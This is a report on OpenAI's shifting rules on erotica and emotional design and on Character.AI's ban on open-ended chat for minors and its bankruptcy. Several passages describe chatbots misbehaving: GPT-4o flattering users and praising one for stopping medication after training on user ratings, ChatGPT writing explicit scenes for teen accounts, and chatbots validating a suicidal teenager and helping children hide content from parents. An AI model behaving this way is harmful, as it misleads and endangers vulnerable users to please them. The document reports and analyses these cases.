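Meta and xAI loosened the rules in products that people were already using. OpenAI published its rules on erotica and announced that it would relax them for adults, but it never released the feature. Its case shows how a company argued for allowing erotica and why it stopped, but not how erotica affects ChatGPT's users. OpenAI also changed its rules on emotional content over the same period, and those changes reached users.

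### The published rules

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave and guides the people who train them. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft on 8 May 2024, with a rule against responding with "not safe for work" content. In a note, OpenAI said it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such content in age-appropriate contexts, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*. Some commentators concluded that AI pornography was coming, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Quartz the next day, "We have no intention to create AI-generated pornography."

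OpenAI relaxed the rule on 12 February 2025. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), it promised users freedom to explore and create "without arbitrary restrictions". Sexual content involving minors became the only content that the model must never produce. Erotica became "sensitive" content, which the model could write in some contexts. OpenAI added that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode", and that it was exploring how to let them generate erotica and gore while still forbidding sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

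Fortune (2025) makes the February revision sound more permissive than it was by describing it as permitting written erotica in appropriate contexts. The 27 October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) still barred erotica outside scientific, historical, news, artistic and similar contexts. In one example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the approved answer builds sexual tension but leaves out explicit detail. A short story is presumably artistic, so the example fits awkwardly with the exception for art, and trainers had to decide when the exception applied.

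OpenAI also gave the two rules different levels of authority. It labelled the ban on sexual content involving minors "Root", which means that no later instruction can override it. It labelled the rule on erotica "System", so OpenAI could change it through its own instructions to the model, but users and outside developers could not. The company could therefore allow erotica on verified adults' accounts without changing the ban on sexual content involving minors.

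ChatGPT did not always follow the written rules. In February 2025, a user reported in the forum thread *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?* that ChatGPT was writing fully explicit material without warning. After Altman's announcement that October, another user complained in *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No* that ChatGPT still refused. Both accounts are anecdotal, and the second user had misread the policy, which had not yet changed.

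### Erotica on minors' accounts

In April 2025 the technology news site TechCrunch registered several ChatGPT accounts with ages from 13 to 17 and asked for sexual roleplay. The chatbot wrote explicit scenes and encouraged the testers to ask for more graphic content, according to Villpress' *OpenAI Addresses Bug Allowing Minors to Generate Explicit Content in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's policies prohibited such replies to minors. The company confirmed the problem, blamed a bug and said it was deploying a fix.

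The fault became known about ten weeks after OpenAI relaxed its rules, which fits the prediction that loosening exposes minors. If OpenAI had trained the model to refuse fewer sexual requests from everyone, a mistake in the separate protections for minors would have had worse consequences than before. But OpenAI never explained the bug in detail, and nobody published a similar test from before February, so a connection is plausible but not established.

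### GPT-4o and the emotional rules

That same week, OpenAI was also dealing with a problem in GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. After an update on 25 April 2025, users found that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. In one widely shared exchange, it praised a user for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained that it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreement highly, and the change weakened other signals that had limited flattery. A few expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the test scores and early user reactions were good, so the company released it. Replika's training on user feedback had carried a similar risk.

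On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder. De Freitas and colleagues later compared this change with Replika's. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, but also began sending some emotionally sensitive conversations to GPT-5 models. Users campaigning under the hashtag #keep4o told Fortune they worried that this happened "without consent or notification".

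Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide in April at age 16, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* quotes their complaint, in which they argued that the chatbot was working as designed when it continually validated "whatever Adam expressed". The lawsuit therefore concerned emotional design and the eagerness to please that OpenAI had tried to remove in April.

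OpenAI responded by promising parental controls within 120 days, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, and released them on 29 September. The controls let parents limit replies about sexuality, body image and risky activities on a linked account. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), the company said it would put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflicted. But Altman wrote in a companion essay that adults who asked for flirtatious talk should get it. OpenAI was already planning stricter rules for teenagers and looser ones for adults, which required telling the two groups apart.

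OpenAI updated its default model on 3 October, changing how the model responded to distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company had worked with more than 170 mental-health experts and cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard safety testing. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, the model should recognise when someone treats it as a main source of emotional support and encourage contact with other people.

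An amended version of the Raine complaint, filed that October, alleges that OpenAI had weakened its rules on suicide in the Model Spec, partly in the February 2025 revision that relaxed the rule on erotica. If so, OpenAI loosened two kinds of rule together, which fits the prediction that other safety rules will weaken. But it may have made both changes because it wanted fewer refusals in general. By late October, the ban on encouraging self-harm had "Root" status, which ranked it above the rule on erotica.

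OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is still several hundred thousand people, probably including many of those most attached to it.

### Altman's post of October 2025

On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health and could now relax the restrictions "in most cases". He said a new version due within weeks would let people choose a more human-like personality, closer to what they had liked about GPT-4o. In December, as age checks became more widespread, OpenAI would also allow erotica for verified adults. eWeek's *OpenAI Eases Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI would apply the teenage settings when it could not confirm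 a user's age.

Two months earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI resisted easy growth, giving as an example that it hadn't put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT. An expert interviewed by Fortune thought the announcement was partly a signal to users who had been demanding such features. OpenAI told the magazine that it was building on the latest Model Spec. Both explanations are believable, since the company had mentioned a "grown-up mode" in February and the #keep4o campaign had shown how strongly some customers felt about warmth.

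Erotica and a friendlier personality carry different risks, though Altman made them look like parts of a single policy by announcing them in one post. Someone can ask for an erotic story once and leave, as with a novel. A chatbot that acts like an affectionate friend every day may do more to create emotional dependence, even if it never mentions sex. Replika sold something close to a combination of the two. OpenAI delivered much of the promised friendliness in November 2025 with GPT-5.1, a warmer model with a choice of personalities.

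### The arguments that autumn

Altman's argument, including his reply to critics the next day, rests on four premises:

1. The mental-health restrictions made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many adults who had no such problems.
2. OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental-health risks and had new tools for dealing with them.
3. Age checks could keep adult content away from minors.
4. Adults should be free to choose such content when it does not harm others.

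Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared erotica in ChatGPT with R-rated films, which American cinemas do not show to unaccompanied children. He also said the company would treat users in a mental-health crisis very differently from other users.

That exception makes the argument harder to put into practice, because an identity document can show a user's age but not her mental state. OpenAI would have to judge from her conversations whether she was in crisis and, if she was, withhold something from an adult who had asked for it. That may be right, but it means the freedom Altman described depended on monitoring users' mental state as well as their age.

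Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, disputed the claim that the company had mitigated the mental-health risks. In a *New York Times* essay on 28 October, he described a text adventure game that was using OpenAI's models in 2021 to write interactive stories. One analysis found that over 30% of players' conversations were explicitly lewd. Some scenes involved children or violent abduction. Users often started these scenes, but the model sometimes steered the story toward them itself. OpenAI then banned erotic uses of its models.

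Adler argued that OpenAI's word was not enough, because some users with mental-health problems had become intensely attached to chatbots and the company had commercial reasons to relax its rules. He did not argue that erotica is always harmful. He wanted OpenAI to publish regular figures on mental-health problems among users. The company had released some estimates the day before, but without earlier figures for comparison, so readers could not tell whether anything had improved.

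This is a strong objection because OpenAI could have answered it with data. The 65 to 80% reduction is a partial answer at most. It measures how often the model's replies fell short of OpenAI's own standard, and better replies may not leave users better off. It also comes from a model that was not supposed to write erotica. OpenAI would have had to test sexual content on a limited group of adults first to learn whether it added to the risk.

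Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, ruled out erotic chatbots at a conference on 23 October, saying, "That's just not a service we're going to provide." In an essay that August, he had argued that companies should not build AI that seems conscious, because people would come to believe it had feelings, form attachments to it and campaign for its rights. He thought that erotic companions moved the industry in that direction and that a responsible company should therefore refuse to make them.

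Suleyman's position is compatible with Altman's premise about adult freedom, because adults can be free to read erotica without any particular company having to write it. Suleyman's argument applies most clearly to a chatbot that claims to desire the user, and less to a one-off erotic story, which need not suggest that the software feels anything. He also expected other companies to build what Microsoft would not, so Microsoft's refusal might only have changed where people found it. The two companies disagreed even though they were close partners and Microsoft was one of OpenAI's largest shareholders.

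The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American anti-pornography group, called on OpenAI to pause the plan. It described sexualised chatbots as "inherently risky" and objected that the industry had no well-defined safety standards, so its concern covered adults as well as children. Child-safety campaigners could also cite the April fault. They argue against relying on age checks because ChatGPT has so many young users that even a low error rate would let many of them reach the content. Someone could accept this argument and all of Altman's other premises, and so want OpenAI to wait for better checks.

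### Two delays and an indefinite postponement

OpenAI missed the December date. Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, moved the launch of what the press called "adult mode" to early 2026. In early March the company delayed it again, saying it wanted to focus on other products. On 25 March the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) covers that report in more detail.

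Much of what we know about the reasons comes from two newspapers' reports of private discussions. The *Wall Street Journal* described the council of mental-health experts that OpenAI had set up in October 2025. The council's members unanimously opposed the plan when OpenAI briefed them in January, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They warned that erotica could lead to unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways round the age checks. One feared that OpenAI would create a "sexy suicide coach".

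That phrase attracted most of the attention. The worry behind it was that a user in despair who regards the chatbot as a lover may give its replies more weight, which could make a failure to discourage self-harm more dangerous. OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits that linked ChatGPT to users' deaths. The council was unanimous, but it had no trial of the product to draw on, so its view is evidence of expert concern rather than measured harm. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, adds that the members were "furious" when they learned that the company intended to go ahead.

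The Decoder reports that Altman announced the feature without telling his employees, and that some of them also questioned how it served OpenAI's mission of building AI that benefits humanity. An unnamed person who reportedly left over the plan told the *Financial Times* that AI shouldn't replace friends or family, according to Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*.

Getting the models to write erotica also proved harder than OpenAI had expected. Its engineers had trained the models for years to avoid sexual content, and now had to reverse part of that training. When they used datasets that included explicit text, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which the engineers struggled to filter out. Those acts are illegal in many places, and OpenAI's rules barred depictions of illegal sexual acts. Fiction about them is often legal, though The Next Web calls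 the scenarios illegal.

The likely reason is that a model learns from all of its training text, and large collections of erotica mix forbidden themes with ordinary ones, often in similar language. Engineers can remove the worst examples before training, but a word filter will miss a story in which only one early sentence reveals that the lovers are brother and sister.

This is some support for the prediction that loosening leads to worse sexual content, and it resembles what Adler saw in 2021. But the model produced the worse content without any later decision to permit it, so this is not a slippery slope by Mayo's definition. OpenAI found the problem before release and did not relax its limits in response.

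Two people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that some investors saw a "relatively small upside" in adult content and wondered why OpenAI would risk its reputation for it. The company was also narrowing its range of products, and discontinued Sora, its video generator, that same week. Investors were reportedly keener on an application that combined ChatGPT with coding tools.

| Reason for the delay or shelving | Basis |
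| --- | --- |
| Other products took priority | OpenAI's public statement in early March |
| Need for long-term research on explicit chats and attachment | OpenAI's statement to the *Financial Times* |
| The expert council's opposition | *Wall Street Journal* report on a private meeting |
| Minors passing as adults | *Wall Street Journal* report on an internal figure |
| Incest and bestiality in the model's output | *Financial Times*, unnamed sources |
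| Investors' doubts | *Financial Times*, two unnamed people |
| Staff objections | *Financial Times*, unnamed sources |

Heise and The Next Web both report that investors played a large part in the decision. How much they mattered is uncertain because the reports depend on anonymous accounts, but the explanation makes commercial sense. Replika had sold its subscriptions partly on sexual content, so removing it threatened the business, whereas ChatGPT had many other ways to make money. OpenAI therefore had little to gain from adult content, and under Volokh's inequality even a modest risk can outweigh a small benefit, so the company didn't need to be convinced that every warning was right.

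### How many minors would have got in?

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's age-prediction system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. NDTV's *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases* describes this as a test result. The *Financial Times* also reported an error rate, which The Next Web gives as about 10% and Heise as over 10%, but neither outlet explains whether the errors concerned minors, adults or both. Neither newspaper's figure comes from an OpenAI publication, so the 12% remains officially unconfirmed.

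The Decoder sets it against about 100 million weekly users under 18. If the rate applied to all of them, the calculation would be

100,000,000 × 0.12 = 12,000,000.

At a 12% error rate, 12 million of 100 million minors would pass as adults. The number admitted to adult mode would probably have been lower, because many teenagers give their true age when they register and get the teenage settings whatever the software predicts. If half of them did so (an invented share), the system would have to identify the other 50 million and, at the same error rate, would miss 6 million. The error rate could be higher among those who lie about their age, because they may also be better at seeming adult.

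How many of these children could have reached erotica depends on what "verified" meant. If every adult had to show an identity document, a wrong age prediction alone would not have let anyone in, but The Next Web reports that OpenAI relied on prediction instead. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the company said it would use the teenage settings when it was unsure of someone's age and let adults verify theirs. Under that design, the children most likely to get through were those the software confidently classified as adults.

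OpenAI could have required stronger evidence that users were adults before unlocking erotica, but this would have wrongly flagged more adults as minors. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of adult users, so each additional percentage point of adults wrongly flagged would have affected millions of people.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI continued with the restrictions for minors while adult mode was on hold. It had added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec in December 2025, after showing them to the American Psychological Association and other outside experts. Under these principles, the model was to take extra care with romantic or sexualised roleplay, explicit content, self-harm and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour.

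On 18 August 2026, OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections within the ordinary app that apply automatically to anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), the model should not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence, call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings. OpenAI's rules thus covered not only sexual content but also emotional design, which Character.AI's early filters for teenagers had largely failed to address.

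Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teenage version is an admission that OpenAI can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. The argument is somewhat persuasive when applied to a chatbot implying that it has feelings, since it can help an adult without doing so. It is less persuasive for subjects on which adults have a reasonable claim to decide for themselves. Some adults also want a chatbot that talks like a friend, as the protests over GPT-4o showed.

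### Common Sense Media's test

On 7 October 2026, Common Sense Media published a test of the new version, which it rated an "unacceptable risk" for users under 18. According to the Indian Express, the testers sent more than 4,000 prompts from US accounts, about half before the August launch and half after. They used free and paid accounts registered at various ages, some linked to a parent's account. Child and adolescent psychiatrists decided which mental-health prompts called for crisis resources and reviewed the replies.

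To check ChatGPT's age prediction, testers sent 982 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. They mentioned middle school, puberty, homework and needing their parents' permission, and sometimes said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged these ages in its replies, but none of the accounts switched to the teenage settings.

Many of the 982 prompts came from the same accounts, so they were not 982 separate chances to detect a child. OpenAI says its system considers how long an account has existed and how it is used, as well as what people write, so a week may not have given it enough information. We therefore can't use the result to estimate what share of real teenagers the system misses, or to confirm or refute the reported 12%. But OpenAI had promised to choose the teenage settings when in doubt, and a user's repeated claims to be 13 should create some doubt.

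Alerts to parents worked little better. The researchers created more than a dozen linked accounts and escalated the conversations to explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, but none produced an alert within the hour allowed. Parents' accounts received four alerts in the whole study. All came from teenage accounts that had already sent hundreds of sensitive prompts over several weeks, so a parent could learn of a crisis long after it began.

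The before-and-after comparison is useful because earlier tests of Character.AI and Grok lacked one. On matched prompts that called for crisis resources, the share of replies with a hotline fell from 33% to 23% after the launch. Referrals to a specific medical or mental-health professional fell from 68% to 58%. Replies also used urgent language less often and became harder to read, going from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model at the same time, so the teenage settings may not have caused the decline. Even so, the results show that a company's handling of crises can get worse while it tightens its rules on romance and feelings.

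ChatGPT also kept some habits that the new rules were meant to remove, such as using language that implied feelings, concern and constant availability. When a supposed teenager told ChatGPT that friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied that they didn't have to stop. Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, and could get round the quiet hours by changing the device's time zone. The Indian Express's account does not report a test of erotic roleplay, so the poor rating is not evidence that the teenage version produces erotica.

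The newspaper printed no response from OpenAI to these findings. In August, Pragya Misra, the company's head of strategy in India, had told the newspaper that the protections follow the account rather than the device, so a teenager and an adult can share a computer and each get the right version. That depends on OpenAI recognising which account belongs to the teenager, and the testers found that it failed to do so.

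### Where adult mode stands in December 2026

Attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, and that its agreeable manner earns people's trust and reinforces delusions, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims. As reported, the claims concern a chatbot whose rules barred most erotica, so OpenAI's main legal risk comes from how ChatGPT responds to people who confide in it.

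In November OpenAI tightened enforcement of its absolute ban on sexual material involving children. Users who ask ChatGPT for such material now see a warning that directs them to specialist help, and OpenAI suspends their accounts for 24 hours. It permanently bans users who violate the rule repeatedly.

Adult mode still has no launch date. OpenAI said in March that the feature would still come eventually, and Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that requests for erotica were still restricted as before. There is no sign of a release since then. OpenAI has not published the long-term research it said it would do before deciding.

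## Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors and its bankruptcy, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI let teenagers keep chatting with ChatGPT but restricted what it could say to them. Character.AI had already tried this with a separate model for minors, and outside testers still found sexual scenes. In November 2025 the company banned minors from open-ended chat with its characters. Less than a year later it was bankrupt and preparing to sell its app, along with users' past conversations.

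### Four weeks' notice

Character.AI announced the ban on 29 October 2025 and said it would take effect by 25 November. Until then, Nolan reported, the company limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit in stages. Active users of all ages averaged about two hours a day in 2026, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. If teenagers were similar, the first limit would have affected only the heavier users.

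Character.AI said it had seen news reports and received questions from regulators, including questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Its earlier measures had targeted particular replies, while the ban addressed the risk of open-ended conversation itself. A perfect filter for sexual content would not stop a 14-year-old from becoming attached to a character, so the ban was aimed at emotional dependence as well as sexual exposure.

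Dupré notes in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors* that the announcement mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any internal safety research. Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, told *The New York Times* that chatbots were not the right entertainment for teenagers. In August he had told *Wired* that his six-year-old daughter loved the app, and that its disclaimers kept users from mistaking a character for a real companion. He changed his position within three months without citing new research, which suggests that outside pressure mattered most. In September, the US Federal Trade Commission had ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they protected minors, and senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before the announcement.

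### Sorting users by age

To enforce the ban, Character.AI needed a more reliable age check than the birthdates users typed in. Anand described an in-house tool that analyses users' chats and the accounts they have connected to the service. According to MEXC News' *Character.AI Halts Teen Chats After Tragedies*, a repost of a Decrypt article, the company combined its own models with outside services, including the identity-verification firm Persona. In such systems, the outside firm usually checks only people who dispute the model's estimate of their age.

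A model that estimates users' ages from their chats has plenty of material on Character.AI, because users spend hours there and often mention school or work. But much of what they type is fiction, so the model has to distinguish the user's age from the character's. It could easily mistake a 40-year-old playing a schoolgirl in a fantasy story for a minor, or a 15-year-old playing a divorced detective for an adult.

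Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing Character.AI, called the ban a "good first step". But she objected that the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect privacy while doing so. She also said it had ignored the possible psychological effects of suddenly cutting off teenagers who had come to depend on its characters. The ban, she added, left in place the design features that encouraged this dependence in both minors and adults.

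Minors could still use other parts of the app. Character.AI said it was building ways for them to make videos, stories and streams with its characters. The Kentucky Attorney General, who sued the company in January 2026, alleges that one of these features, Stories, let users under 18 set up explicit and romantic scenarios between characters.

Stories probably carries less risk of emotional dependence than open-ended chat, because a teenager who arranges a scene between two characters acts more like an author than a romantic partner. The format does little to prevent exposure to sexual content, since a scene can be just as explicit when the user is not in it. If Kentucky's allegation is right, Character.AI removed the feature most likely to create attachment but left some sexual content available. The allegation dates from the first weeks after the ban, and the company may have changed Stories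 since.

### The effects of the ban

Judging the ban requires knowing how many accounts Character.AI reclassified as belonging to minors, how many minors could still use open-ended chat, and how many adults it locked out by mistake. Neither the Illinois Attorney General's summary of the states' concerns nor the company's bankruptcy statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), gives these figures. ParentsTogether Action and Common Sense Media ran their 2025 tests before the ban, so those tests can't show whether it worked. A useful new test would apply Common Sense Media's method for checking ChatGPT's age prediction to Character.AI over several weeks.

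The app's total number of users is only weak evidence of the ban's effect. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reported 20 million monthly users in February 2025. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reported about 12 million in October 2026. The ban may explain part of this fall, but probably not most of it. Declared minors held about a tenth of US accounts in early 2025. If they made up the same share of active users worldwide, losing all of them would account for 2 million of the 8 million users lost. The ban's share would be larger if teenagers used the app more than adults did, or if the age model also found many minors who had lied about their age.

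Adults had other reasons to leave. In May 2026, 404 Media's *lobotomized character ai is showing what ai enshittification looks like* reported complaints about advertisements, new content filters and "invasive age verification". The company had also withdrawn several popular models. One user called the replacement "lobotomized" and said it narrated action but often didn't take part in dialogue.

Replika's users had used the same word in 2023, but the cause may have been different. Character.AI was cutting its computing costs at the time, partly by moving to models that other developers had released. Switching to a cheaper model can make a character seem colder even if the content rules have not changed, so it is hard to tell from users' complaints how much harm the restrictions did.

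It is also unclear how teenagers reacted to losing their characters. They had 27 days to prepare, while Replika's users had no warning. But the research on other companion apps found stronger reactions when a company removed something that supported the relationship, and open-ended chat was the whole basis of these relationships, so Jain's concern was reasonable. Testing it would have required surveys before and long after the change, as with Replika.

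### The attorneys general's criticism

On 14 October 2026, two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general filed a notice with the court. They warned possible buyers about the problems they would have to deal with and reserved the right to object later, but did not yet ask the judge to block a sale. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the states complained that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, that users could get round them, and that a buyer could reverse them.

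The hardest complaint to answer is that the ban could be reversed. Character.AI imposed it voluntarily, so a new owner could lift it unless a law, court order or settlement prevented that. A buyer trying to make a loss-making app profitable would also have a reason to want teenagers back.

The ban could also reach only users the company recognised as minors, which is a serious weakness. It would still have removed many children who had given their real age, but its effectiveness depends on how many others it missed.

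The states' investigations found that chatbots had exposed young users to sexualised and violent conduct, encouraged children to use illegal drugs and helped them hide content from their parents, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). The New York attorney general's office also cited weak age checks, according to UA.News' *40 US state AGs demand Character.AI data protections*, which relays a report from The Verge. But the states began investigating in 2024, so some of these findings may describe the app before the ban. That makes them weaker evidence that the ban had failed, though they are still good reasons to bind a buyer.

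The states wanted any buyer to verify users' ages effectively, limit minors' chats, add safeguards for users in crisis and let users delete their data. At the first hearing, their lawyer, Abigail Ryan, told the judge that the states were also negotiating a settlement with Character.AI. The company's lawyer, Erin Fay, said she had heard the states' concerns "loud and clear", but that nobody had yet offered to buy the user data or the chatbot business.

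### Why Character.AI ran out of money

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, the part of US law that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. It hoped to find a buyer who would keep the app running and said it would otherwise shut the app down. Disney had already agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology.

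Colin Adams, who had succeeded Anand as chief executive, explained the company's finances in a court declaration. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats the main figures from 404 Media's report on it.

| Item | Amount per month |
| --- | --- |
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | $7.0 million |
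| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Revenue from all sources, highest month | $5.3 million |
| Loss, as of August 2026 | $8 million to $9 million |

(The computing and salary figures for 2026 are averages, calculated from totals of $56.1 million and $19.7 million over eight months.)

Companion chatbots are expensive to run because the model has to generate every reply, so the people who use them most cost the most. A subscriber who paid $9.99 a month could talk for two hours a day, and most users paid nothing. Finance.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reports an estimate that Character.AI earned about 44 cents per active user in August 2026 and spent 58 cents on computing for each. At those rates, adding users would have increased the losses.

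The company cut its costs by moving to cheaper hardware, reducing its staff, and adapting models that others had released instead of developing its own. It also introduced advertisements in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. These measures reduced its losses but did not end them.

### Whether the restrictions ruined the company

Supporters of looser rules could argue that giving in to pressure hurt Character.AI, which banned minors from open-ended chat, imposed age checks on adults, and was bankrupt within a year. The company's own account gives this argument some support, since it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In another court filing, it said that possible legal liabilities, its dealings with regulators and its high costs had contributed to its lack of cash.

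But Character.AI had struggled with profitability "at all times", Adams wrote. Monthly revenue never rose above $5.3 million, so in 2024 computing alone cost at least $8.5 million a month more than the company earned. The first wrongful-death lawsuit did not come until October 2024, and the ban came a year later. According to PYMNTS, Character.AI was already considering a sale or new funding in August 2025.

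Revenue also grew after the ban. In mid-2025 it was running at about $30 million a year, or $2.5 million a month. Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained* dates the $5.3 million monthly peak to August 2026, nine months after minors lost open-ended chat. Subscriptions brought in $2.8 million of that, which matches the highest monthly subscription figure Adams reported, and advertising brought in the rest. The ban did not cause a lasting collapse in income, though revenue might have grown faster without it, especially from advertising, which depends on how many people use the app.

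Bot Mutiny's account gives no figure for legal costs, but the company would have lost money even without them. Computing and salaries averaged about $9.5 million a month in 2026, while revenue in its best month was $5.3 million, leaving a loss of about $4 million before legal costs.

The lawsuits are also a poor argument against tightening the rules, because they resulted from the earlier failure to protect minors and concerned what chatbots had said to children before the ban. If Character.AI had kept minors on the app, it would probably have faced more lawsuits.

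The restrictions may have done more damage by discouraging investors. Character.AI approached 28 potential funders and received one offer, which proved unworkable, according to Finance.ua. Investors might have stayed away because of the lawsuits, the loss of teenage users, or the company's losses on its average user, and these figures don't show which of these reasons mattered. Many employees also left because they doubted the company would survive. Larger AI companies have covered similar losses with new investment or income from other products, but Character.AI had neither. Tighter rules may have hastened its bankruptcy, but its costs are enough to explain why it failed.

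### Selling the conversations

A bankrupt company's property goes towards paying its creditors, and Character.AI's property included its users' chats. The sale contract it filed on 16 November listed account and profile information, characters created by users, the content of conversations, and the data sets used to train its models (Exame, *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats*, 2026).

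The states used the same figures as Kentucky's complaint, more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. Those counts stop at March 2025, so the current totals may be higher. According to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*, the chats came with profiles and internet addresses that could help identify the writer. The sale also included Character.AI's risk scores for users it had flagged. Some of the chats were sexually explicit, and in others people had told "therapist" characters about eating disorders, self-harm or thoughts of suicide.

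The company's privacy policy stated that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". But it also allowed the company to disclose users' data, including chat transcripts and voice recordings, as part of a sale of the business or negotiations for one, according to CBS News. The two statements may be legally compatible, but a teenager confiding in a chatbot would hardly have expected such disclosures.

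The opening bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose it. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential, according to Xataka's *Character AI está en quiebra*. After the backer was revealed to be Octave, a New York investment firm, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog and a court-appointed representative examining consumers' privacy dropped their objections to the choice of bidder. Judge Brendan Shannon accepted the bid as the starting point for an auction.

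On 20 November, a coalition that had grown to 42 attorneys general formally objected to the sale. They argued that bankruptcy did not excuse Character.AI from privacy laws, and asked the judge to reject the sale or at least remove children's chats and other sensitive data from it. They also said the contract did not require the buyer to keep Character.AI's privacy promises or honour deletion requests, and that the buyer could resell the data without telling anyone.

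The contract offered some protection. It excluded data that Character.AI was legally required to delete before the sale closed, transferred records of users' privacy choices, and stated that users' consents allowed the buyer to keep processing the data for the same purposes as before. But the states were worried about what the buyer would do after the sale, and these terms mostly described Character.AI's actions and obligations before it.

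The 2025 sale of the genetic-testing company 23andMe offered a possible compromise. States had wanted each customer to give express consent before the company transferred genetic data, which the company called impractical with 13 million customers. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, several states agreed not to oppose the sale once it included safeguards such as a permanent right to have genetic data deleted, and the court approved it. That buyer was an institute controlled by 23andMe's founder, so customers knew who would hold their data, while Character.AI's users knew far less about Smirks and Pangs.

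### The December auction

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with $24.7 million in cash. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that Character.AI valued the whole bid at about $32 million. Disney won its $20 million licence and acquired some of the company's legal claims. Judge Shannon still had to approve both sales and scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. Character.AI expected to complete the sales by about the end of the year.

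In one important concession, Character.AI said that no accounts of users under 18, or their associated data, would go to Smirks and Pangs. This is close to the minimum the states had demanded for children, and their objection probably helped bring it about. Adults' accounts and chats would transfer. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* reports that the company said this was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because the new owner would run the platform and existing users would need their histories.

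That answer is fair for people who have spent years with a character and would lose it if the buyer received an empty app. It doesn't apply to someone who left in 2023 and doesn't want the character back. The company could have kept current users' histories and asked former users before transferring theirs.

The exclusion of minors also depends on the age model that enforced the ban. If the model misclassified a 15-year-old as an adult, that user's chats would presumably go to the buyer. It is also unclear how the company will treat users who have turned 18 since writing their chats. Someone who used the chatbot at 15 in 2023 would be 18 by the sale, and under a rule based on current age, the buyer would receive what they wrote as a child.

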